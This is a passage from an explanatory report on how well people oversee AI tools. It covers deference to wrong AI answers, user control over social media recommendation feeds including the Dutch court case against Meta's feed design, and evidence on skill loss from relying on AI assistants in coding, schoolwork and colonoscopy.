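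Experts can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions less weight than they deserved, and that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. Specialists are therefore not reliably good at deciding when to defer to AI.

### Catching fewer errors with the same overall score

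A person who checks an AI's work is most useful when she makes different mistakes from the AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) examined whether people still make different mistakes when an AI helps them. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI model was lying or whether a plan for a robot was safe. Three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

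One kind of help showed people up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. On the questions that Sonnet had got wrong when tested alone, groups were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. On the questions Sonnet had got right, help raised the groups' accuracy by 7.3 points. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy went from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. For every 1,000 questions, groups would have corrected about 127 of Sonnet's errors without help and about 71 with it.

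In a second kind of help, Google's Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers for people to edit. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini had got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Detection of unsafe robot plans also fell, from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's.

Offering alternatives did little to prevent this, even though people saw Sonnet's answers in random order with no sign of which it preferred. In a test about lying AI models, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time.

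The size of the fall is uncertain because Shi and colleagues collected the conditions in separate studies, and the records do not show that they assigned people at random. The groups may therefore have differed from the start. On some factual questions, the AI that gave the help also had no web search, while the version used to identify errors did, so some of the missed corrections may reflect worse advice rather than greater deference. Still, the results were similar for both kinds of help and match what we would expect if people adopted the AI's mistakes along with its right answers.

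### Checking without finding the error

People can also check an answer and still miss its errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, so a record of their activity would have made them look careful. But their checks were not the ones that would have exposed hidden defects, and they sometimes misread the evidence. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others.

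In the main experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Someone who looks for support for a claim can often find a page that seems to provide it.

People can often tell that an AI tool makes some mistakes, even without a warning. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 81.6% of participants who had not been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 93% of those who had been warned. Yet participants who accepted more of the AI's biased advice tended to rate it as more helpful. They may have noticed some errors and assumed they had caught them all.

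### When errors are rare

Few people would keep using an assistant that was wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave's participants used an assistant like that for seven questions, Marcoccia's used one that was nearly always wrong, and every teacher in the Greek experiment saw a wrong mark. Participants presumably relied on habits from everyday life, where chatbots are right far more often. If so, following 80% of wrong answers may have been a sensible habit that failed in the laboratory.

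When an AI makes fewer errors, they do less harm in total, even if people stop checking its answers. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, a user who follows 80% of the wrong ones accepts 400 errors. If only 1% are wrong, a user who follows every answer accepts 10. Not checking may be reasonable for forty routine emails.

As AI tools become more accurate, each remaining error is probably harder to catch. If checking an answer takes a minute, a careful user finds an error about every two minutes when half of the answers are wrong, but only about every 100 minutes when 1% are. Checking everything is then worthwhile only if an average error would be worse for her than losing 100 minutes. She would be right to stop checking most answers, but would then miss the occasional error that loses her a job or a contract. Feedback would also help less, since 99 times out of 100 it would confirm that the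 assistant was right.

There is some evidence that people relax when an AI tool seems reliable. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, although they gave its predictions too little weight overall. Shi and colleagues cite older research on automation in which people monitored the machine worst when they trusted it most.

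Real errors also differ from planted ones in where they occur. Shaw and Nave placed their errors at random, so people working alone would have done equally well on the questions the chatbot got right and those it got wrong. In Shi and colleagues' data, where the errors were Sonnet's own, groups without help were right on about 76% of the questions Sonnet got right and 37% of those it got wrong. Because people would often have been wrong anyway on the questions AI gets wrong, they lose less by following a real error than the planted ones suggest, but they are also less able to catch it.

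Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people would stop saying "I don't know" as readily if the AI were usually right. Testing this at realistic error rates would take a lot of data. Shaw and Nave recorded 9,593 attempts to answer a question across three experiments. If their chatbot had been wrong only 1% of the time, it would have given fewer than 100 wrong answers, and participants would have looked at about half of them.

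## How much control people exercise over recommendation systems

The participants in those experiments could see the AI's answer, but a recommendation system gives its user less to check. She makes no request to compare the result with, and the next post appears whether or not she approves of the last one. She also can't see what the system left out. The engineering graduate can find a false claim that an assistant adds to her letter because it is on the page, but if a professional network ranks a suitable trainee job 400th in her feed, she will probably never learn that it exists.

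This makes it hard to plant a wrong answer in a feed and count how many people accept it. Researchers have mostly studied whether people know that software selects what they see, whether they use the controls platforms provide, and what changes when they do.

### How a feed works, step by step

In most large feeds, software first collects perhaps a thousand candidate items out of many millions. It might take them from accounts the user follows, topics she has watched before, or whatever is popular among people with similar habits. The user has some influence over this step because she can follow or unfollow accounts, block keywords, or tell the platform not to recommend a channel.

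A model then ranks the candidates by predicting how she will respond to each of them. A simple version estimates the chance that she will like a post and the chance that she will comment on it, then combines the two using weights that the company chooses:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment)

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a photo from her sister and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For a stranger's angry post about politics, the chances are 5% and 4%. If a comment counts ten times as much as a like, the photo scores 0.30 and the angry post 0.45, so the angry post appears first. If a comment counts only twice as much, the photo scores 0.22 and the angry post 0.13, so the photo appears first. Her tastes are the same in both cases, and only the weights differ. She normally can't change the weights, so her main choice at this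 stage is whether to turn off personalised ranking, if the platform allows it.

The platform then records what she does and uses it to choose the next items. Some signals are explicit, such as a like or a click on "Not interested", and others are implicit, such as how long she watches before moving on. TikTok relies heavily on implicit signals and advises people who want to curate their feed to "simply use and enjoy the app". To measure how quickly a feed adapts, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, had test accounts search for a topic, watch 25 of the results, and then watch every video on that topic that came up in the feed. When the topic was sports betting, it made up 44.5% of the next 200 videos, compared with 1.5% for accounts that had skipped everything.

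A user influences her feed constantly, but often without meaning to. If she pauses to look at a car crash in her feed, the system can count that as interest in car crashes. She also can't respond to items she never sees, so the system's record of her tastes covers only what it has already shown her.

### Knowing that software makes the selection

In *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds*, Eslami and colleagues (2015) studied 40 Facebook users and found that more than half did not know that software filtered their feed. When friends' posts were missing, participants often thought those friends had decided to exclude them. Some people were surprised and angry at first when they learned about the filter, but most were satisfied with their feeds by the end of the study.

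People probably know more now, if only because many apps have separate tabs for recommended posts and posts from accounts the user follows. Current surveys cover this only indirectly. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports a Gallup survey which found that nearly all Americans use products with AI features, but 64% don't realise it. When Pew Research Center asked which technology first came to mind as AI, the most common answer was chatbots, at 29% (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

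Neither survey shows that people think their feeds are unfiltered. Someone may know that TikTok picks her videos without calling this AI. But if she hears advice to be careful with AI, she may think of ChatGPT and not of her TikTok feed.

People who know that a system selects what they see may still not know how to change the selection. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% were unaware of its "Not interested" button. Of those who knew about it, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or about 46% of everyone surveyed. Most of the people who had not used the button did not know it existed.

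### Whether the buttons work

The largest independent test of YouTube's controls is *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. It used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Depending on random assignment, clicking the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, nothing. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations were too similar to the videos people had rejected.

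Mozilla found that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these bad recommendations and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented only 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

Liu and colleagues got a very different result for the "Not interested" button. They played 40 videos on a political or religious topic on each test account, then tried several ways to clear the topic from its recommendations. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the unwanted videos from the homepage.

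Both results could be right, because the two studies tested different behaviour. The test accounts repeatedly rejected unwanted videos and did not go back to watching the topic. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube as they normally would, so they may have rejected a video and later watched something similar. Mozilla also counted the recommendations shown beside a video as it plays, where Liu and colleagues found that none of the methods had much effect. The button seems to work for people who use it as persistently as the test accounts did, and much less well for everyone else.

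The people Liu and colleagues surveyed thought "Don't recommend channel" worked better than "Not interested". This contradicted the researchers' own test but matched what happened to Mozilla's volunteers. So people who know about these controls may have a fairly good idea of their effects in ordinary use.

When Mozilla paired rejected videos with later recommendations, only about 2.3% of the control group's pairs were too similar. Preventing 11% of those isn't much, but it doesn't mean that feeds were full of videos like the ones people had rejected.

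TikTok's button did well in the more recent tests by Kaplan and colleagues. In one experiment, they copied the history of an account that liked cooking videos to several new accounts, then made the copies behave differently:

| What the account did with cooking videos | Share of its next videos about cooking |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

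The accounts in the last row watched each cooking video before rejecting it, yet their feeds ended up statistically indistinguishable from those of accounts with no interest in cooking. The explicit signal must therefore have outweighed the implicit one. The button clearly worked better than skipping in ten of 15 longer runs, which covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. But users can reach it only through the "Share" menu or by holding a finger on the video, and many may not know it's there.

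The researchers then had some accounts go back to watching a topic they had rejected. These accounts got significantly more of the topic in 11 of 15 runs if they had skipped it for 200 videos, and in 5 of 15 if they had used the button. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse and worry that a change in behaviour can override what a user has explicitly asked for. The accounts watched every video on the topic that appeared, but the summary gives the impression that topics return once people merely stop objecting to them.

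A feed that didn't respond to renewed viewing would frustrate someone who had become interested in cooking again. But the same responsiveness is a problem for someone trying to give up betting, because the software may treat one evening's lapse as a change of mind and can't easily distinguish the two from viewing time. Betting did return less often than the other topics, in two of five runs after skipping and one of five after using the button.

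All of these buttons require the user to see an unwanted video before she can reject it. Mozilla recommended tools that let people define their interests in advance, and some newer controls let users describe in words what they want to see. A request such as "more marine engineering, no betting" makes a feed a little more like an assistant, because the user can compare the results with what she asked for. She still can't see what the software left out, and the company decides how much weight to give her request relative to what she watches.

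### A legal right to switch off profiling

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives people a more drastic option. It requires very large online platforms, those with over 45 million users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The European Commission (2025) says this lets people choose whether to see content based on the algorithm's suggestions or on other criteria, such as chronological order.

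Even without profiling, a platform still selects what appears in a user's feed. TikTok's unprofiled feed shows videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world, according to Digital Watch's *TikTok adapts to EU regulations*. Choosing this feed stops the company from using her past behaviour to pick videos, but it doesn't let her pick them herself.

There seems to be no public figure for how many people use the Article 38 option. Fabbri (2026) notes in *Ineffective by design* that the Commission was looking for contractors in August 2025 to help it find out how often users switch to such feeds or adjust other settings. The closest figure comes from a July 2023 survey of active X users in the United States, reported by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. It found that 76% were on the ranked feed, which was the default, and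 24% were on the chronological one. Those who had chosen the chronological feed used X somewhat more often and were more likely to use it for serious news, so the share on that feed may be lower among casual users.

### Bits of Freedom against Meta

A right to switch feeds gives people little control if the app keeps undoing their choice. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that in 2025 Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed, but it was not prominent, and the apps returned to the profiled feed after the user closed them. Users who wanted the chronological feed had to select it again each time they reopened the app. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, people who chose the alternative feed also lost direct access to features such as private messages.

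The group and other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025, and the group later sued Meta in Amsterdam. On October 2, shortly before a Dutch general election, the district court ruled in the group's favour. The judge reasoned that moving to another part of an app is not a deliberate choice to go back to profiling, and that making people choose repeatedly wears them down. The court ordered Meta to remember each user's choice and to make the option easy to reach where it had been hard to find. Meta had two weeks to comply or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

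Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the election, which was less than four weeks away. Fabbri takes the two arguments together as a sign that the company did not intend to comply at all. The courts gave Meta until December 31, and most Dutch users had the new controls by January 6, 2026. About 4% had to wait until at least mid-March.

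In March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old maximum in 50 days. In the appeal, Meta no longer contested the finding that it had broken the law, though it still disagreed and planned to contest it in full proceedings. It has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The ruling covers only users in the Netherlands.

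The appeal court rejected one of Bits of Freedom's arguments, that a small downward arrow beside the words "For you" did not make it clear enough that another feed existed. It thought users would plausibly recognise the arrow as a menu. The court may be right, but the judgment mentions no test with users, and nearly half of the people Liu and colleagues surveyed did not know about a button in one of YouTube's menus.

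Meta's auditors at EY had also reached a different conclusion from the district court. They found that the option was available and "directly and easily accessible", according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a review of audits under the Digital Services Act. The review criticises such audits for overlooking how users experience the controls. An auditor can confirm that a setting exists by opening the app once, but has to close and reopen the app to discover that the choice doesn't last.

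Even people who look carefully can struggle to tell whether such a setting works. In Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), a policy adviser describes months of checking whether Meta had complied with the order. Meta introduced the changes in stages and often showed groups of users different versions of the same screen. When testers saw something unexpected, they couldn't be sure whether it was an experiment, a bug or a breach of the order. They needed help from users, lawyers and technical experts before concluding in August that Meta seemed to be complying. An ordinary user who ends up back on the profiled feed has far less chance of working out why.

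YouTube may be next. In March 2026, EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, filed a complaint alleging that YouTube's option for recommendations without profiling is counter-intuitive and hard to reach.

### What changes when people switch

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested whether switching feeds on X would give people back control over what they see and think. Without X's involvement, they randomly assigned users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Because some participants had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, the researchers could measure the effect of turning ranking on separately from the effect of turning it off.

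| Change in the share of users who | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those in the last column are. The last column comes from about three times as many people, so a small sample can't explain its lack of significant changes. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

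The asymmetry probably arose because ranking changed whom people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranked feed contained more posts from political activists, especially conservative ones, and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. Some users began following the activists whose posts they saw, and turning ranking off doesn't unfollow those accounts. The chronological feeds of people the researchers had moved to ranking contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

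A user who switches to the chronological feed after years of ranking therefore doesn't get the feed she would have had without ranking. To get closer to that, she would have to go through the accounts she follows and remember which ones she found through recommendations.

This explanation isn't certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as wanting more control, and may have reacted differently to the same posts. The results also come from one platform, under one owner, at one time. But a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, which academics ran with Meta, also found that turning ranking off didn't change political attitudes.

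Whether this counts as a loss of control is debatable. Nobody made these users follow anyone, and people have always changed their minds after reading things. But they had chosen a feed that showed only accounts they had picked, and after seven weeks of ranking, their picks were different. They could have observed every step without noticing the overall direction, because each step was a decision to follow one more account.

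Switching to a chronological feed may still change how people distribute their attention. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated how such a feed would affect an online debate if users saw only opinion leaders whose posts they had already shared. Users would engage less on average but spread their attention more evenly among those leaders, and the debate would be less divided into separate camps. The study calculated these effects without testing them on real users, who might react by following other people or leaving.

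### Whether low use means satisfaction

Platforms could reply that people leave the controls alone because they like what they get, and some evidence supports this. Users became more engaged when Gauthier and colleagues moved them to the ranked feed, and most of Eslami's participants were content once they knew how their feeds worked. A quarter of X's active users had found the chronological option and stayed with it, so the default didn't stop everyone from switching. Choosing from thousands of posts is also tedious, and a person may sensibly leave it to software.

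In interviews for *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025), users of Mastodon, a social network whose feeds are mostly chronological, generally preferred that order. But some missed having software push the most relevant posts to the top.

If low use mainly reflected satisfaction, however, making a control easier to use shouldn't increase its use much. The results in Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* suggest that it does. Volunteers who had the extension's one-click button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own controls, which took at least two clicks. People varied so much that this difference could be due to chance. It became statistically significant only when Mozilla left out everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, a questionable step because it selects people by the behaviour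 the test was measuring. The volunteers had also signed up for a project called RegretsReporter, so they were probably less satisfied than most.

People may also not use a control because they think it's useless. Many of the 2,757 people Mozilla surveyed felt that YouTube's controls did nothing to change their recommendations. They were too pessimistic, judging by Mozilla's own results, but people who believe a control does nothing have no reason to keep using it.

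Time spent on a feed is also not good evidence that people want what it shows them. Gauthier and colleagues found that ranking increased engagement but had no significant effect on how satisfied people were with their lives. Milli and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asking Twitter users about posts from their ranked feed and from a chronological one. The ranked feed contained more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected for them.

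What people say they want isn't always a reliable guide either. Someone may tell a researcher that she wants more documentaries because it sounds better than admitting she enjoys celebrity gossip, and a feed based on her answer might bore her. Milli and colleagues also found that ranking posts by users' stated preferences could show them fewer posts from the other political side. But when a person's clicks conflict with her stated wishes, a feed ranked by engagement follows the clicks, usually without telling her about the conflict.

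The changes in the Netherlands offer a better test of the satisfaction argument than any of these studies. Since early 2026, Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram have had an easier way to find the feed without profiling, and their choice lasts, while users elsewhere in the EU have kept the old design. Meta is in the best position to compare the share of people using that feed in both places. If the share is about the same, most users probably do prefer the profiled feed. If it is much higher in the Netherlands, the old design was keeping people from a choice they wanted to make.

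## Whether help today becomes replacement later through lost skill

An Instagram user who regrets leaving the profiled feed can switch back in seconds, but a skill that has faded from disuse takes much longer to recover, and the person may not know they have lost it. An assistant could therefore eventually replace its user without her ever deciding to let it.

Suppose the engineering graduate gets her trainee post and has an AI assistant write reports on how the ship's sensors are performing. In her first month, she rejects a draft that corrects far too much for temperature, an error she recognizes because she worked out such corrections by hand at university. Three years later, she gives the same instructions and reads the drafts just as carefully, but she no longer has a sense of how large the correction should be, so she approves the same mistake.

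The argument behind this example has three premises: overseeing a tool takes some of the skill needed to do the task, people need practice to gain and keep that skill, and using the tool takes that practice away. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators in 1983. If all three premises are true, a user's oversight can weaken while her habits stay the same, and help turns into replacement without a single moment when she hands the task over.

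The least certain step in the argument is that the tool takes practice away. An assistant removes some practice, but it can also explain things a person would have skipped, let her attempt work that was beyond her, or leave her more time to read. The argument covers both people who never learn a skill and people who lose one they had, but most of the experiments are about learning, and there is much less evidence on experienced people.

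### Solving problems after the AI has gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans in total. Some participants worked through a series of problems with a GPT-5-based chatbot that already had the solutions, while others did the same problems without it. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem.

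| Experiment | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Second, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third, reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment.

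The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could meet that standard by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this removed 25% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the chatbot appeared, and the gap between the groups was six points.

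Skipping problems accounts for at most a little over half of the gap in each experiment, so people who had used AI also got more wrong when they tried. It's less clear that they had become less persistent in general. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, and some may have been annoyed at having just lost a tool that solved such problems in seconds.

The results also don't show that anyone lost a skill. The people without AI had just practised on similar problems, with the correct solution shown after each mistake, and many of the AI users had missed that practice. In the second experiment, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI.

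People chose how to use the chatbot, which weakens this comparison. The few who ignored it solved 89%, 12 points more than people who never had it. Both groups had worked without its help, so those who ignored it were probably more able or more determined to begin with, although the first test didn't detect a difference.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people learn what they are capable of by struggling with problems on their own. If so, someone who always has help may lose practice and also misjudge her own ability. Liu and colleagues leave this to future research.

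### Six ways of learning with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied the skills programmers need to supervise AI. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once, and gave them two short tasks using it. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors. The quiz did not test code writing, which the researchers expect to matter less as AI tools spread.

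The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15% of the total (Shen and Tamkin give 17%), and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the AI users had met fewer errors during the tasks. The median AI user ran into one, while the median programmer without AI ran into three and had to fix them.

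The researchers watched screen recordings of the AI users and sorted most of them into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
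| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so we can't tell from the scores whether one way of working teaches more than another. But the scores suggest that how much work a person hands over doesn't reliably predict how much they learn. Like the four people in the first row, the two with the highest scores had the assistant write their code, but they then asked about it. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores.

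The lowest scores came from people who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code. Anthropic's scheme counts asking the AI to check finished work as augmentation, but someone who always relies on the AI to check her work gets little practice at spotting the AI's errors.

The AI users seem to have noticed at least some of the loss. They rated their own learning lower than the other group did, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But they reported this after the quiz, which may have shown them what they didn't know.

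The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants were told to finish the tasks as fast as possible. Programmers who expected to use Trio at work would have had more reason to learn it. But newer coding agents need far less input than this assistant did, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to reduce learning further.

Other programmers describe a similar loss over longer periods. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most junior developers said learning through AI tended to be shallower than learning by reading and by trial and error. Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially. These people noticed a change, but nobody tested whether they were right about its size.

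### Lower exam marks that students did not notice

School students were less perceptive in an experiment by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The experiment involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised problems, and then they took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned each class to practise with their books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints instead of answers.

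Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the book group on the practice problems but 17% worse on the exam, where they scored about 27% compared with the book group's 32% or so. Students with the hint-giving version did about as well on the exam as the book group.

Bastani and colleagues think students who used the chatbot did worse on the exam mainly because they had asked it for answers instead of solving the practice problems themselves. The chatbot might also have taught them the wrong methods, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for answers. But these students did not do clearly worse on the exam questions that matched practice problems where it tended to make logical errors.

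After each exam, the researchers asked students how much they had learned and how well they had done. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored about five marks in 100 lower than the book group, but they did not rate their learning or performance significantly lower. The loss may have been hard to notice because it was small and no student could see the mark she would have got without AI. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because students with the hint-giving version thought they had done better than the book group when they hadn't. Access to AI seems to have led them to overrate their work.

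The researchers also asked students how much exam time they would trade for access to the chatbot. Those who had used the ordinary version offered about two minutes more than the book group.

### When AI helps people learn

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite result for 211 American undergraduates. The students had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on a short test taken without it. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their later essays, also written without AI, were better in style and relevance.

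The two experiments differ in which part of the work the AI took over. The Turkish students had the chatbot solve maths problems, then had to solve similar ones themselves in the exam. The undergraduates with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, and were tested on what they had learned about the subject. The extra reading probably helped them on the test, which didn't measure writing. They had practised writing less, yet their later essays also improved, perhaps because they understood the subject better.

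How the students used AI also seemed to matter. Contractor and Reyes classed 49% of the AI users as augmentation users, who mostly asked for explanations, and 32% as automation users, who mostly had AI draft their essays. The augmentation users kept their gains on the test a week later. The automation users wrote better essays while they had AI, but lost that advantage without it.

These students judged the effect of AI quite well. Those who had used it estimated a benefit close to the real one, while those who had worked without it expected a larger one. It may be easier to be right about AI when it helps, since most people expect it to. But the groups that gained most also thought they had gained most, which suggests they were judging from experience and not just repeating a general belief.

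### Doctors working without their usual help

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using such a system for some examinations. The study included only examinations done without it.

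The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It also notes that the examinations were not assigned at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, detection may already have been falling, or a seasonal change may have contributed.

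Even if the fall was real, the doctors could hardly have noticed it. They each did an average of 34 examinations without AI in the second period, so with a fall of six percentage points, each doctor found adenomas in about two fewer patients. A doctor has no immediate sign that she has missed an adenoma, and a difference of two patients over three months could easily be chance.

A larger trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

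| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. They showed no clear lasting benefit afterwards, so there is no good evidence that they learned anything from the AI either.

The Norwegian results don't rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, they are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish result, although the two studies counted different growths. The AI also made no clear difference to how many growths these doctors found while they had it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case they would have kept getting most of their usual practice.

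Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. Earlier research found that doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking it, and a doctor who has picked up that habit could plausibly drop it again. That would reassure a hospital that stops using AI, but a doctor who uses it every day, and who is supposed to see what it misses, wouldn't have the chance to recover.

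### Whether losing an obsolete skill matters

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Some feared losing the skills they need to supervise Claude, a problem the company calls the "paradox of supervision". One worried less about being unable to do the work alone than about being unable to use AI safely. Another had stopped exploring the settings of new tools and now had to ask the AI about things that used to come to mind immediately.

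These employees had noticed a loss, or at least the risk of one. The survey can't show how many others had lost skills without noticing, because it collected opinions and didn't test anyone's skills. The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to respond.

Other employees thought the loss was harmless. One admitted to losing software engineering skills but said "I just don't need them anymore!" and expected to be able to relearn them. Another doubted that programming would ever go back to how it was. Programmers have given up skills before. When newer languages began to manage memory automatically, most programmers lost a deep understanding of how memory works, but they could build more because they no longer had to think about it.

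This is a good reply for many skills. Few people need to do long division by hand, and a programmer who forgets how to format a chart can ask AI to do it and see whether the result looks right. People can also use the time they save to learn other skills, which may be more useful than the ones they lose. Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, and 36.9% described taking on work that had previously been beyond them.

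Losing a skill is a problem when a person still needs it to check the tool. Programmers can forget about managing memory because the software that does it works predictably and they seldom have to inspect it. An AI assistant's work varies more, and its mistakes can look reasonable to anyone without the right experience. A security engineer at Anthropic described a solution from Claude as clever in a dangerous way, like something a talented junior engineer might propose. The skills that suffered in Shen and Tamkin's experiment are also needed for checking, since the quiz tested whether people could understand code and find errors in it. As AI becomes more reliable, people will need fewer skills to check it, but the graduate can't safely forget how large a temperature correction should be while she still has to answer for the report.

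A skill can also matter because other skills depend on it. Adults can leave fractions to a calculator, but Liu and colleagues point out that children who never master them will struggle with algebra. A learner can't easily judge which skills are obsolete because she doesn't yet know what they lead to. One senior engineer at Anthropic had learned to program without Claude and could judge its work, but thought that someone earlier in their career would need to make a deliberate effort to keep improving.

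Relearning a skill later works only if there is time. A programmer can spend a week getting back into practice, but a doctor whose AI system fails during an examination can't. The programmer also has to realise that she needs the practice, and the Turkish students did not realise how little they had learned even after taking an exam.

Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay sharp. This should also show them whether they still can, but the habit may be hard to keep up when Claude is so easy to use. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After the researchers gave stricter warnings, about 25% still did.

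## Why rules that separate assistance from replacement are hard to enforce

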